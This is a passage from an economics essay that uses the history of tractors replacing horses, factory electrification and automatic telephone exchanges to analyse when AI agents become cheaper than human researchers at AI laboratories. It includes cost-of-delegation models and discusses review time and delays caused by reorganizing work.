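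This made horses cheaper to keep just as tractors were competing with them. Horses also became cheaper to buy. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices had halved since 1920, although only 1.3% of farms there had a tractor. Farms and cities elsewhere no longer wanted their horses, and tractor dealers in California shipped trade-in horses to the South. The spread of tractors elsewhere thus gave Southern farmers a reason to delay buying their own.

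### The end of breeding

Horse breeders cut back long before most farmers gave up their teams. Breeding a horse is profitable only if the grown animal sells for more than it cost to raise. Olmstead and Rhode calculated the ratio of price to rearing cost and found that when it fell by 10% and stayed down, the number of foals relative to the herd fell by about 7% to 9%. By the mid-1920s the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) as ten years earlier. In 1931 the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to maintain the herd.

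From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of new investment in pulling power, except in the worst years of the Depression, but they still supplied 60% of all pulling power in 1930. The average age of draft animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half by 1935. Most new investment was already going to tractors while the number of horses still made the outcome look uncertain.

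Tractors took a long time to replace horses partly because farmers already owned working horses. A farmer with a healthy six-year-old horse had already paid for it, and often did best to keep it and buy a tractor when the horse grew old.

### Whether adoption was slow

Economists have often judged that tractors spread too slowly. Sally Clarke estimated that Corn Belt farms of at least 100 acres should have had a tractor in 1929, but found that only about half did. She blamed a lack of credit. Gross doubts this, because about 80% of Midwestern farms had cars around 1930 and only 25% had tractors.

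Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the slow switch from horses to tractors can be explained without obstacles to adoption. In their model, farmers can rent any quantity of tractors, horses, labor and land each year, so small farms, scarce credit and horses already owned don't delay the switch. Farmers choose the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices, and the model still produces the slow S-curve in the data.

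Wages are one reason. Horse work needed more labor than tractor work, and inflation-adjusted farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.7 between tractors and labor but only 1.1 between horses and labor, so farmers with tractors could more easily use less labor when wages rose. With wages held at their 1910 level, their model has about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s.

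The other reason is that tractors improved. The average tractor's price changed only modestly after 1920, but its quality more than doubled by 1955. Without these improvements, the model predicts far too few tractors, especially after 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri think others mistakenly saw adoption as slow because they treated a tractor from 1910 as equal to one from 1960.

This is a strong result, although the model was partly fitted to the data. Its settings were chosen to match the quantities of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, and productivity was adjusted to match farm output each year, so the test is how well it predicts the quantities in between. It does well for tractors. For horses, it predicts too steep a fall after 1940, which suggests that farmers kept their animals for reasons the model leaves out. Gross also objects to its use of a single measure of tractor quality for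 the whole country. A 1925 tractor worked well on a wheat farm but could not replace the horses on a corn farm at any price.

The strongest evidence that friction mattered would be a finding that farms with better access to credit or information adopted tractors much earlier than similar farms with the same crops, wages and choice of tractors. Olmstead and Rhode knew of no comprehensive data on individual farmers that would allow this comparison.

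### Why cheaper horses could not save the horse

If an incumbent becomes less useful, its price can fall until someone wants it again. This helped horses for a while, but it had a limit. A farmer gains from having a horse only if

V > u + p,

where V is the value of its work in a year, u is its yearly upkeep (feed, shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time) and p is its purchase price spread over its working life. A tractor limits V, because nobody will pay more for a horse's work than a tractor would charge for the same work.

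Suppose a horse costs $90 a year to keep and its purchase price adds another $10 a year. If a tractor can do the same work for $95, the horse can still compete if its price falls by half. If the tractor's cost falls to $85, which is less than the horse's upkeep, even a free horse would cost the farmer $5 a year more.

Researchers disagree about how much the price of horses mattered. Olmstead and Rhode think its fall helps explain the delay in switching to tractors, particularly in the South. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, holding horse prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. Cheaper feed must have mattered more, because it lowered the cost of upkeep. But upkeep also took hours of human work every week, which became more expensive when wages rose in the 1940s.

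Some farmers were fond of their animals and kept them even when they failed this test. In 1940 only 6% of the horses and mules that left farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, but by 1956 close to half did.

### Whether people resemble horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1966, when horses had only recently disappeared from American farms. His warning seemed timely in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed well below that level. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

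Brad DeLong, in *What would "peak human" look like?* (2015), uses horses to test a standard argument that technology does not cause lasting unemployment. The argument is that machines make goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on other things, which creates work for anyone the machines replaced. DeLong points out that, by the same reasoning, horses should have found enough work to pay for their oats. DeLong argues that people avoided the horses' fate in the past because every machine that replaced muscles or fingers still needed a human brain to control it, but computers could now take over that role too.

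Demand for horses stayed strong through the railway age because each new machine replaced them at only some tasks. Until about 1900, anyone who predicted their decline was wrong. Even in 1915, a tractor sales booklet said that farms would always need some horses for light jobs. The fact that workers stayed employed after earlier machines arrived is therefore weak evidence that they will stay employed when a machine can do nearly everything they do.

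Economists often answer with comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at every task can contribute by doing the one where they are least behind. But that contribution may not cover the worker's upkeep. Suppose a tractor can plow ten acres or haul forty loads a day, and a horse can plow one acre or haul two loads. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor has time to haul four more loads. At 20 cents a load, the horse has added 80 cents. If it costs a dollar a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

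There are better replies to the comparison with horses. People can operate the new machines, own them and live on the income, and vote for taxes, benefits or limits on automation. Horses could do none of this and depended on a human lobby, the Horse Association of America, to campaign against tractors. People can also change jobs. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, the number of American farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6.0 million in 1960, and many of those who left found work in cities.

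Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, adds that the comparison is circular because it starts from the assumption that AI will be a perfect substitute for people. Demand for human labor would vanish only if all spending went to things made without human work at any stage. Even if AI took over 85% of the economy, and human labor accounted for only 30% of the value of the rest, 4.5% of all spending would still pay for human labor. Albrecht thinks the share would probably be higher, because when goods have become cheaper, consumers have tended to spend the savings on labor-intensive services.

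This is a good argument against complete replacement, but near-total replacement does not require perfect substitution. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate the elasticity of substitution between tractor work and horse work at about 5.5, which is high but finite, whereas perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity. At that value, halving the relative cost of tractor work multiplies the ratio of tractor work to horse work by about 44. A farm that had used equal amounts of both would then use horses for only about 2% of the work. Albrecht's 4.5% is also a share of spending, which by itself does not show how many people that spending could support.

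### One occupation in one industry

Most of these replies concern people in general, who could still earn a living if AI replaced human researchers. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company may live well after losing the job. Money that customers save through cheap AI might pay for more nurses, but it would not keep researchers employed. Being able to change jobs protects researchers but could speed up their replacement, since those with other offers have less reason to stay on at lower pay. Voting would preserve research jobs only if it led to rules requiring human researchers.

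The ability to use machines does affect what happens within a single occupation. Every tractor still needed a driver, but a farm worker with a tractor produced far more than one with a team of horses, so fewer workers could do the work. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for farm labor by at least 1.7 million workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Albrecht gives the relevant test for researchers who direct AI agents: a person and an AI together must produce enough more than the AI alone to cover the person's pay. The test is easiest to meet where a mistake is very expensive and a person can catch it.

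Employment also depends on demand for the product. Albrecht cites James Bessen's finding that power looms reduced the labor needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that textile employment grew for decades before it fell. Employment in AI research could also grow before it falls if experiments become much cheaper.

A horse was worth keeping as long as its work covered its feed and care. A researcher's work has to cover more than living expenses, because a laboratory must match what the researcher could earn elsewhere. AI research could therefore lose most of its people while their work was still worth many times what they need to live on.

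## What an AI agent costs against a researcher

A laboratory can compare the cost of an AI agent with that of a researcher one task at a time. The agent's cost includes the price of running it and the cost of a researcher's time to review its work and, if the work is no good, do the task.

Let a be the cost of one attempt by the agent, r the hours a researcher spends reviewing it, and p the chance that it succeeds. The task would take a researcher t hours by hand, and an hour of the researcher's time costs w. Doing the task by hand costs wt. Delegating it costs a + wr, plus a further wt if the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. Delegation is therefore cheaper when

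a + wr + (1 − p)wt < wt,

which simplifies to

a + wr < pwt.

The left side is the cost of each attempt, and the right side is the value of the human time that an attempt saves on average.

If a researcher costs $300 an hour, or about $600,000 a year, a three-hour task costs $900 to do by hand, and a half-hour review of an agent's attempt costs $150. An agent that succeeds 23% of the time saves an average of $207 of human work per attempt before the review is counted, so it can cost at most $57 per attempt without losing money. At a 46% success rate, it saves $414 and can cost up to $264. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the price worth paying because the review cost stays the same.

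Both success rates come from OpenAI's November 2026 report. OpenAI estimated that its agents, without human help, completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in March and 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

Even a free agent isn't worth using unless its success rate, p, is greater than r/t, the review time as a share of the task time. For a six-hour task that takes an hour to review, p must be above 17%. OpenAI's agents fell short of that in March, so a lower price would not have made them worth using. At October's success rate of 35%, the laboratory could pay up to $330 per attempt.

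### Slow review and missed mistakes

The table shows the most that an agent may cost on the three-hour task.

| Chance of success | 15 minutes of review | 30 minutes of review | 1 hour of review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23% | $132 | $57 | Never pays |
| 25% | $150 | $75 | Never pays |
| 46% | $339 | $264 | $114 |
| 79% | $636 | $561 | $411 |

The 25% and 79% rows show how much the kind of task matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). If a researcher needed three hours to do either kind of task and half an hour to review an agent's work on it, the laboratory could pay over seven times as much for an agent to do a check as to do a coding task.

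Some OpenAI researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop", which suggests review isn't always quick. At a 46% success rate, delegating the three-hour task costs more than having a researcher do it if review takes more than about 83 minutes, even if the agent is free.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. Let q be the chance that the agent's work is wrong and the reviewer accepts it anyway, and let L be what the mistake eventually costs. The laboratory avoids redoing the task but pays L later, so the most it should pay for the agent falls by q(L − wt). If this happens in one task in twenty and each mistake costs $3,000, the limit falls from $264 to $159. A mistake that misleads a researcher for a week costs $12,000, and delegation loses money if that happens in more than about one task in forty. Researchers also make mistakes, so only the additional ones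 should count against the agent.

In other ways, the formula undervalues agents. It counts an attempt that needs help as a failure, even though such an attempt can still save time. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If one attempt in five succeeds after an extra hour of a researcher's attention, each such attempt saves two of the three hours, which would raise the limit in the example from $264 to $384.

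A laboratory can also run several agents on the same task if it has an automatic test for success. If each attempt had a 46% chance of success and failures were independent, three attempts would produce at least one success 84% of the time. Agents built on the same model probably fail at many of the same tasks, so the real gain would be smaller.

### What $2,400 a day buys

At the list prices that outside developers pay, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Epoch AI's Emberson estimates a similar growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. One in ten researchers was already above $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000.

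A hypothetical researcher who costs $300 an hour costs $2,400 for an eight-hour day. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost the same amount.

$2,400 buys attempts at about nine three-hour tasks at the break-even price of $264 each. About five would fail, and redoing them by hand would take around 15 hours. Nobody can work 15 hours every day, so at least some of the spending probably pays for work that researchers would never have done by hand. Most of the questions Claude answered for Anthropic's new hires were also additional work.

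For additional work, the comparison with a researcher's time no longer applies. If v is the value of a successful result, and nobody will redo a failed attempt, using an agent pays when

a + wr < pv.

An experiment might be worth $600 to the laboratory but cost $900 to do by hand. Without agents, nobody would run it. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its work takes half an hour to review, the experiment is worth trying when the agent costs less than $126. Running it this way increases the agents' share of the research without taking work from anyone, and adds half an hour of reviewing for a researcher.

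### List prices and the laboratory's own costs

The Rundown AI points out that the dollar figures do not show what OpenAI pays to run its agents. A list price has to cover chips and electricity, but it can also include profit and part of the cost of training the model, which the laboratory has already paid. If running an agent costs OpenAI a quarter of the list price, the median researcher's $2,400 of daily use costs the company $600, and a $264 limit allows $1,056 of use at list prices.

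The laboratory's real cost could also be close to the list price. If customers are waiting for computing time, every hour an internal agent uses is an hour the laboratory can't sell. The laboratory could instead use the same chips for training or experiments. The real cost is the value of the chips' best alternative use, which may be almost nothing when they would otherwise stand idle and very high when they are scarce.

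An episode at OpenAI suggests that its chips usually have other uses. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing capacity for one kind of training experiment on these models fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Figures for spending on agents may also leave out much of the cost of the experiments they run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most long agent runs. A person with less computing time might have thought longer and run fewer experiments. A laboratory that compares only the agent's own price with a salary could therefore think the agent is cheap when its experiments make it expensive.

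### Changes in what researchers delegate

The success rate rose from 23% to 46%, but the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated also changed, so agents did not necessarily become twice as good. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 60% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate are easy, the overall rate is 46% without any improvement in the agents.

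The mix of tasks can also shift the other way, toward harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If people give agents harder work as they come to trust them, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI reports success by task length, which helps, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

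The success rates are uncertain too. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were unclear and had failed, a measured success rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 37%.

Still, better delegation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because agents also improved quickly on METR's tests, where METR chooses the tasks. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

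### Trading colleagues for agents

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

If these respondents cared only about their team's output over the three months, their answer implies that a team of ten cut to six would produce at least as much with agents as the full ten would without them. Each remaining person would do the work of at least 1.67 people.

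The trade compares six people with agents to ten people without them, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could dismiss 40% of its researchers. OpenAI's researchers already have agents, and dismissing 40% of them would leave six people with agents in place of ten people with agents. If agents make each researcher more productive, losing four of them might reduce the company's research output more than it would have before they had agents.

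The answer also implies a price for the agents. At $300 an hour, four colleagues cost $9,600 a day, or $1,600 for each of the six who stay. That is well below the $2,400 list price of the median researcher's use. The two would be equal if researchers cost $450 an hour. This check is rough, since a good researcher may be worth much more than their salary, but it is a reason to doubt that all of this use would be worthwhile at list prices.

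Nobody in the survey had to lose a colleague. Three months is also short enough that a team could get through it by having agents carry out ideas the missing colleagues had already suggested. Real budgets would be better evidence. If managers who could spend the same money on people or computing time kept choosing computing time, that would show how they value one more agent against one more researcher.

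### Whether longer tasks cost more

If the cost of using agents rises faster than task length, agents might be able to do a week's research long before they can do it cheaply. The crossover would then come well after agents match researchers' ability.

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord looked for signs of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He took a METR chart of how agents' time horizons grew with spending and divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length. This gives an hourly rate that can be compared with the $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

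GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An older OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour at its full horizon, the task length at which it failed half the time, which was an hour and a half. At their cheapest task lengths, models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, and those with longer horizons tended to cost more.

Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. But METR seemed to have estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of an earlier model, and Ord warned that the true costs could be several times lower.

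A more basic problem is that Ord's method can overstate the hourly cost, because it divides the spending limit on each task by the model's horizon. The chart shows the limit a model needs to reach a given horizon, and a model reaches that horizon partly by succeeding at much longer tasks, which need a high limit. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and needs a $40 limit because of its successes on four-hour tasks. Ord's method gives $20 an hour, but the four-hour tasks cost at most $10 an hour, and the two-hour tasks may have cost much less.

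In METR's records of individual attempts, by contrast, GPT-5's successful attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. Among recent leading models, successes near the time horizon typically cost about 3% of the human cost, and this percentage has not risen as horizons have grown. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons have doubled about every three months. Successful attempts may cost less than failed ones at tasks of similar length, but for most models the median cost is still well below the human cost when failures are included.

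Longer tasks cost more whether agents or people do them. On METR's tests, agents seem to be limited by their ability, and price adds little further delay.

METR's costs may understate the cost of using agents for everyday laboratory work, where requests are often vague and a researcher has to check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that agents handle inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Agents at 3% of the human cost could become thirty times as expensive and still cost less than people, but that leaves out the cost of review, which doesn't fall with the price of computing.

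The cheaper option can also change partway through a project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people need roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. In mid-2026, agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made bigger gains than people would have for the same money, but only up to a total of about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. After that, the agents had used up most of the improvements they could find, and people would have been cheaper. These amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If people could make training 1% faster for $1,000, both agents would have fallen behind before spending $200.

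### When partial automation is cheaper

Companies can also automate part of a task instead of delegating all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much they choose to automate. A company pays for a certain level of AI accuracy, and people deal with whatever the AI leaves uncertain. Higher accuracy saves more human time, but each improvement costs more than the last because additional data and computing yield smaller and smaller gains. Past some point, further accuracy costs more than the labor it saves.

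A simple cost curve shows how this could keep people at work. Researchers spend 100 hours a month on some kind of task, at a cost of $30,000. Having AI do a share x of it costs K·x/(1 − x), which rises without limit as x approaches 1. The total cost is lowest when people keep a share of

√(K/30,000).

The human share of the work shrinks much more slowly than the cost of AI. If K is $1,200, people keep 20% of the work. If the cost of AI falls by three-quarters, so that K is $300, they still keep 10%. K would have to fall to $3 to bring their share down to 1%.

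Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, AI that interprets images, using data on 420 tasks in 263 occupations. They found that if each company develops its own system, it is worth automating work that makes up only about 11% of the labor cost of these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if many companies use the same system, because they split the development cost. In that case, the systems they adopt do the large majority of each task.

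The 11% figure is a poor guide to AI laboratories because they have already developed their models for customers. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their argument depends on the last part of a task remaining very expensive to automate. My simple curve assumes this, since its cost has no upper limit. But if agents can do the last part at a finite price, and that price keeps falling, the laboratory will eventually have no reason to keep people on the task.

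The change is more abrupt in the model by Banerjee and colleagues, which has no rising cost of accuracy. After the change, the task never needs to go back to people if the cost of AI never rises again and the cost of people stays the same.

OpenAI's tasks currently look more like partial automation, because people often intervene even in the longer tasks that succeed. Better agents would need less help, but people would still spend time on review. In the three-hour example, an agent that succeeded every time would leave people with half an hour of review, a sixth of the original work. The laboratory could reduce that time only by reviewing faster or leaving some work unchecked.

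## Delays from rebuilding the workplace

A laboratory that wants its researchers to spend less time on review has to reorganize the work around its agents. Factories and telephone companies had a similar problem when they replaced steam engines and switchboard operators. They had arranged everything else around the engines and operators, so the new machines were of limited use until they reorganized, which sometimes took decades.

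### From one engine to many motors

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

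Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. By 1891 engineers had worked out that a motor was usually cheaper than a steam engine for a factory that needed little power. Large factories reached the crossover later, because big steam engines used fuel more efficiently.

At first, owners put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms by turning the mill's shafts. Other factories of the 1890s divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor, an arrangement engineers called group drive. Under unit drive, which became the most common method in the 1920s, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Some older plants kept their shafts much longer, including a shoe factory in Maine that used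 them until 1962.

The table sets the spread of motors beside the growth of productivity in American manufacturing, calculated from Devine's figures.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Change in output per hour of work over the previous ten years | Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1899 | under 5% | +15% | −10% |
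| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electricity's share of capacity passed 10% soon after 1900 and was still well short of 90% in 1929, so its takeover time was more than 25 years. Measuring capacity instead of work done probably makes the switch look faster than it was. Under group drive, one motor could serve many machines because they rarely all needed full power at once. Under unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so total capacity was often five to seven times as large. Suppose half of a factory's machines run from a 100-horsepower steam engine, and the other half have their own motors, totaling 500 horsepower. Electricity then has 83% of the capacity but drives only half the machines.

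### Why the gains came late

Saving fuel was never a strong reason to electrify. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

The large gains came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, factories could arrange machines in the order of the manufacturing steps, so workers spent less time moving materials. Overhead cranes could use the space that belts had filled. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a factory could expand without rehanging its shafts. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so they may describe the best cases. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works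 said he would have put in motors even if the motors had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

Factory owners couldn't make all of these changes alone. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. Factories also needed cheap electricity. They bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity from utilities in 1909 and for 57% by 1919.

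Even so, David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that were still too useful to replace. To illustrate, a hypothetical factory sells $120,000 of goods a year and spends $50,000 on materials and $3,000 on fuel. Replacing its steam engine with a motor saves a quarter of the fuel, or $750. A new building designed for unit drive would raise output by 25% with the same workers and machines, adding $30,000 in sales and $12,500 in materials, for a gain of $17,500. If the building costs $20,000 a year in interest and wear, the owner is better off staying in the old one. But a competitor who needs a new building anyway gains the $17,500 by choosing a unit-drive design. In this example, the motor is cheaper than the engine from the start, but most of its value comes only when someone builds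 a new factory.

Electrification doesn't explain all of the 1920s surge in productivity. David and Wright point out that the end of mass immigration from Europe had made industrial labor 50% to 70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. Still, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, as we'd expect if new layouts mattered.

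### Water and steam in American mills

To electrify, factories had to both replace old equipment and reorganize, so it's hard to tell how much each delayed the change. American flour and lumber mills are a useful comparison because switching from water to steam required little reorganization. A steam engine supplied the same turning motion as a water wheel, so the rest of the mill could stay as it was.

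Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) assembled about 80,000 census records of these mills from 1850 to 1880 for *Gaining Steam*. In 1860, 29% of the mills that had opened since the previous census used steam, compared with 8% of the surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier. By 1880 the shares had risen to about 47% and 12%. New mills were roughly four times as likely to use steam, although the existing ones tended to be larger and had more to gain from it.

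Hornbeck and colleagues then fitted a model of mill owners' decisions to these patterns. They estimate that switching from water to steam cost an owner about two months of revenue. About 93% of this was money already spent on dams, wheels and other waterworks that the owner could not resell. The remaining costs, including refitting the mill, came to only 1.4% of annual revenue.

Old equipment could delay steam for several decades, even though only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, because many new mills also chose water. Steam lowered the cost of each additional unit of output by about 9%, but its fixed operating costs were roughly three times those of water, so it was a poor choice for a small mill. Some small mills later grew enough for steam to suit them, but by then they had their own waterworks to write off. In the model, steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 if switching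 costs nothing, and in 1877 if switching is impossible.

### Automatic telephone exchanges

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened its first automatic exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last manual one in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why full automation came almost ninety years after the invention. AT&T had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

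AT&T was slow to adopt automatic switching partly because the early machines weren't good enough. Its pilot tests in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service than operators provided. Automatic switching took about another decade to connect calls as quickly and accurately as operators did. AT&T recommended it for large cities in 1917 and opened its first automatic exchange within a few years of the machines matching operators.

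But during those early decades AT&T also had to fit the machine and the business together. Operators did much more than plug in wires. They helped callers who did not know a number, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. An automatic exchange therefore needed

- new telephones with dials, and customers willing to use them,
- new directories and a new way of writing telephone numbers,
- new arrangements for billing, information and emergency calls,
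- equipment to connect automatic exchanges with manual ones,
- new wiring, and sometimes a new building,
- regulators' approval for any change in prices.

Telephone numbers were a serious obstacle to dialing. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits on the dial, so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.

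Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why such links can block automation. A company has several activities, and each activity combines a task of its own with one task that they all share, as call switching was at AT&T. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2. Using the same method for both tasks, whether people or machines, lowers it by a further β. If an activity would otherwise cost 1, its cost is

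- 1 − β when people do both tasks,
- 1 − α/2 when a machine does only the shared task,
- 1 − α − β when machines do both.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the cost is 0.85 with no automation, 0.90 with only the shared task automated and 0.65 with everything automated. Automating only the shared task therefore raises costs, even if the machine is free, while automating everything lowers them by almost a quarter. Automating only the shared task raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2, and the company then has to choose between changing nothing and paying to change every task. The model doesn't provide an estimate of β for AT&T, but local census data are consistent with a new exchange changing much more than switching. After a city got a new exchange, its telephone industry employed fewer operators and more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

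The sixty years after Norfolk have a different explanation, which is mostly the same as for the reaper. Small users reached the crossover last. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling its size roughly quadruples them. With 45,000 subscribers, there are over a billion. Switching by hand therefore became much harder as a city grew, while small towns managed well with a few operators. AT&T started with the largest cities, and automatic exchanges served 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least one automatic exchange, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

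Automating telephone exchanges took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, so the delay was not unique to American regulation. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so we can't tell from this comparison whether competition would have made the switch faster.

### The case for slow diffusion, and a reply

Studies of many technologies also find long delays. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, although newer technologies spread faster. A later study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, found that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still use the technologies they have adopted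 only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

These lags start at invention, so they include years when a technology was still crude or expensive, and they cover countries far from the inventor. A laboratory that uses its own model is about as close to the inventor as a user can be, so 45 years, or even 15, is a poor estimate of its delay.

Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, apply the study of diffusion to AI. They separate the invention of a method from its development into products, and both from the time people take to adopt those products and adapt to them. Progress in models alone is therefore a poor guide to when AI will change the economy. Even inside AI companies, agents handle much shorter tasks than their benchmark scores suggest.

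The forum reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't make a technology ordinary, and that AI could transform society slowly and still be unlike anything before it. This may be right, but it doesn't refute the claim about speed.

The more relevant reply is that AI runs on computers people already own. Hornbeck and colleagues used their model to compare two hypothetical technologies that half of all firms would eventually adopt. A technology with high fixed costs and low running costs, like steam, takes 16 years to reach 47% of firms. One with low fixed costs and high running costs reaches 47% in the first year, even though switching away from old equipment is just as hard. They give large language models as an example of a technology that small firms can use without much fixed investment. The rapid growth in use at Anthropic in 2025 and at OpenAI in 2026 fits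 this prediction.

Both sides can be right because they describe different stages. Starting to use an agent in an existing job is easy, much as putting a motor in the basement at Taftville was fairly easy. Narayanan's argument applies more strongly to the reorganization that comes afterward, and we can't tell from usage figures whether that has happened.

### Which delays an AI laboratory faces

An AI laboratory avoids several of the delays that factories had. Its work is already in code, so an agent can use the same files, commands and tests as a researcher, and the laboratory doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out before it can adopt one. It also doesn't depend on outside toolmakers as much as factory owners did, because if a model handles its software badly, it can train the next one to do better.

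General Electric is an encouraging precedent for a company that uses its own invention. By early 1892, 43 electric motors were driving separate groups of machines at its works in Schenectady, New York. Seven years later, electricity still accounted for less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories.

AT&T also made its own equipment, but it is a less encouraging example than General Electric. A likely reason is that General Electric could convert one workshop without disturbing the next, whereas AT&T's customers had to be able to call each other even if their exchanges were of different kinds. An AI laboratory resembles both companies in part. One team can let agents run its experiments while another does not, but the teams share code, computing capacity and often the model they are building. AT&T also had to persuade millions of customers to dial their own calls,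 while a laboratory has to change the habits of far fewer people, its own employees, many of whom understand the tool unusually well.

New mills adopted steam fastest because they had nothing to replace. A new AI company could likewise design all its work around agents, but training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can enter. Such a fresh start is more likely to come from new teams and projects within the existing laboratories. A new project can choose its own rules for testing and recording work, while one halfway through a large training run has good reason to keep the rules it has.

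### What a laboratory still has to rebuild
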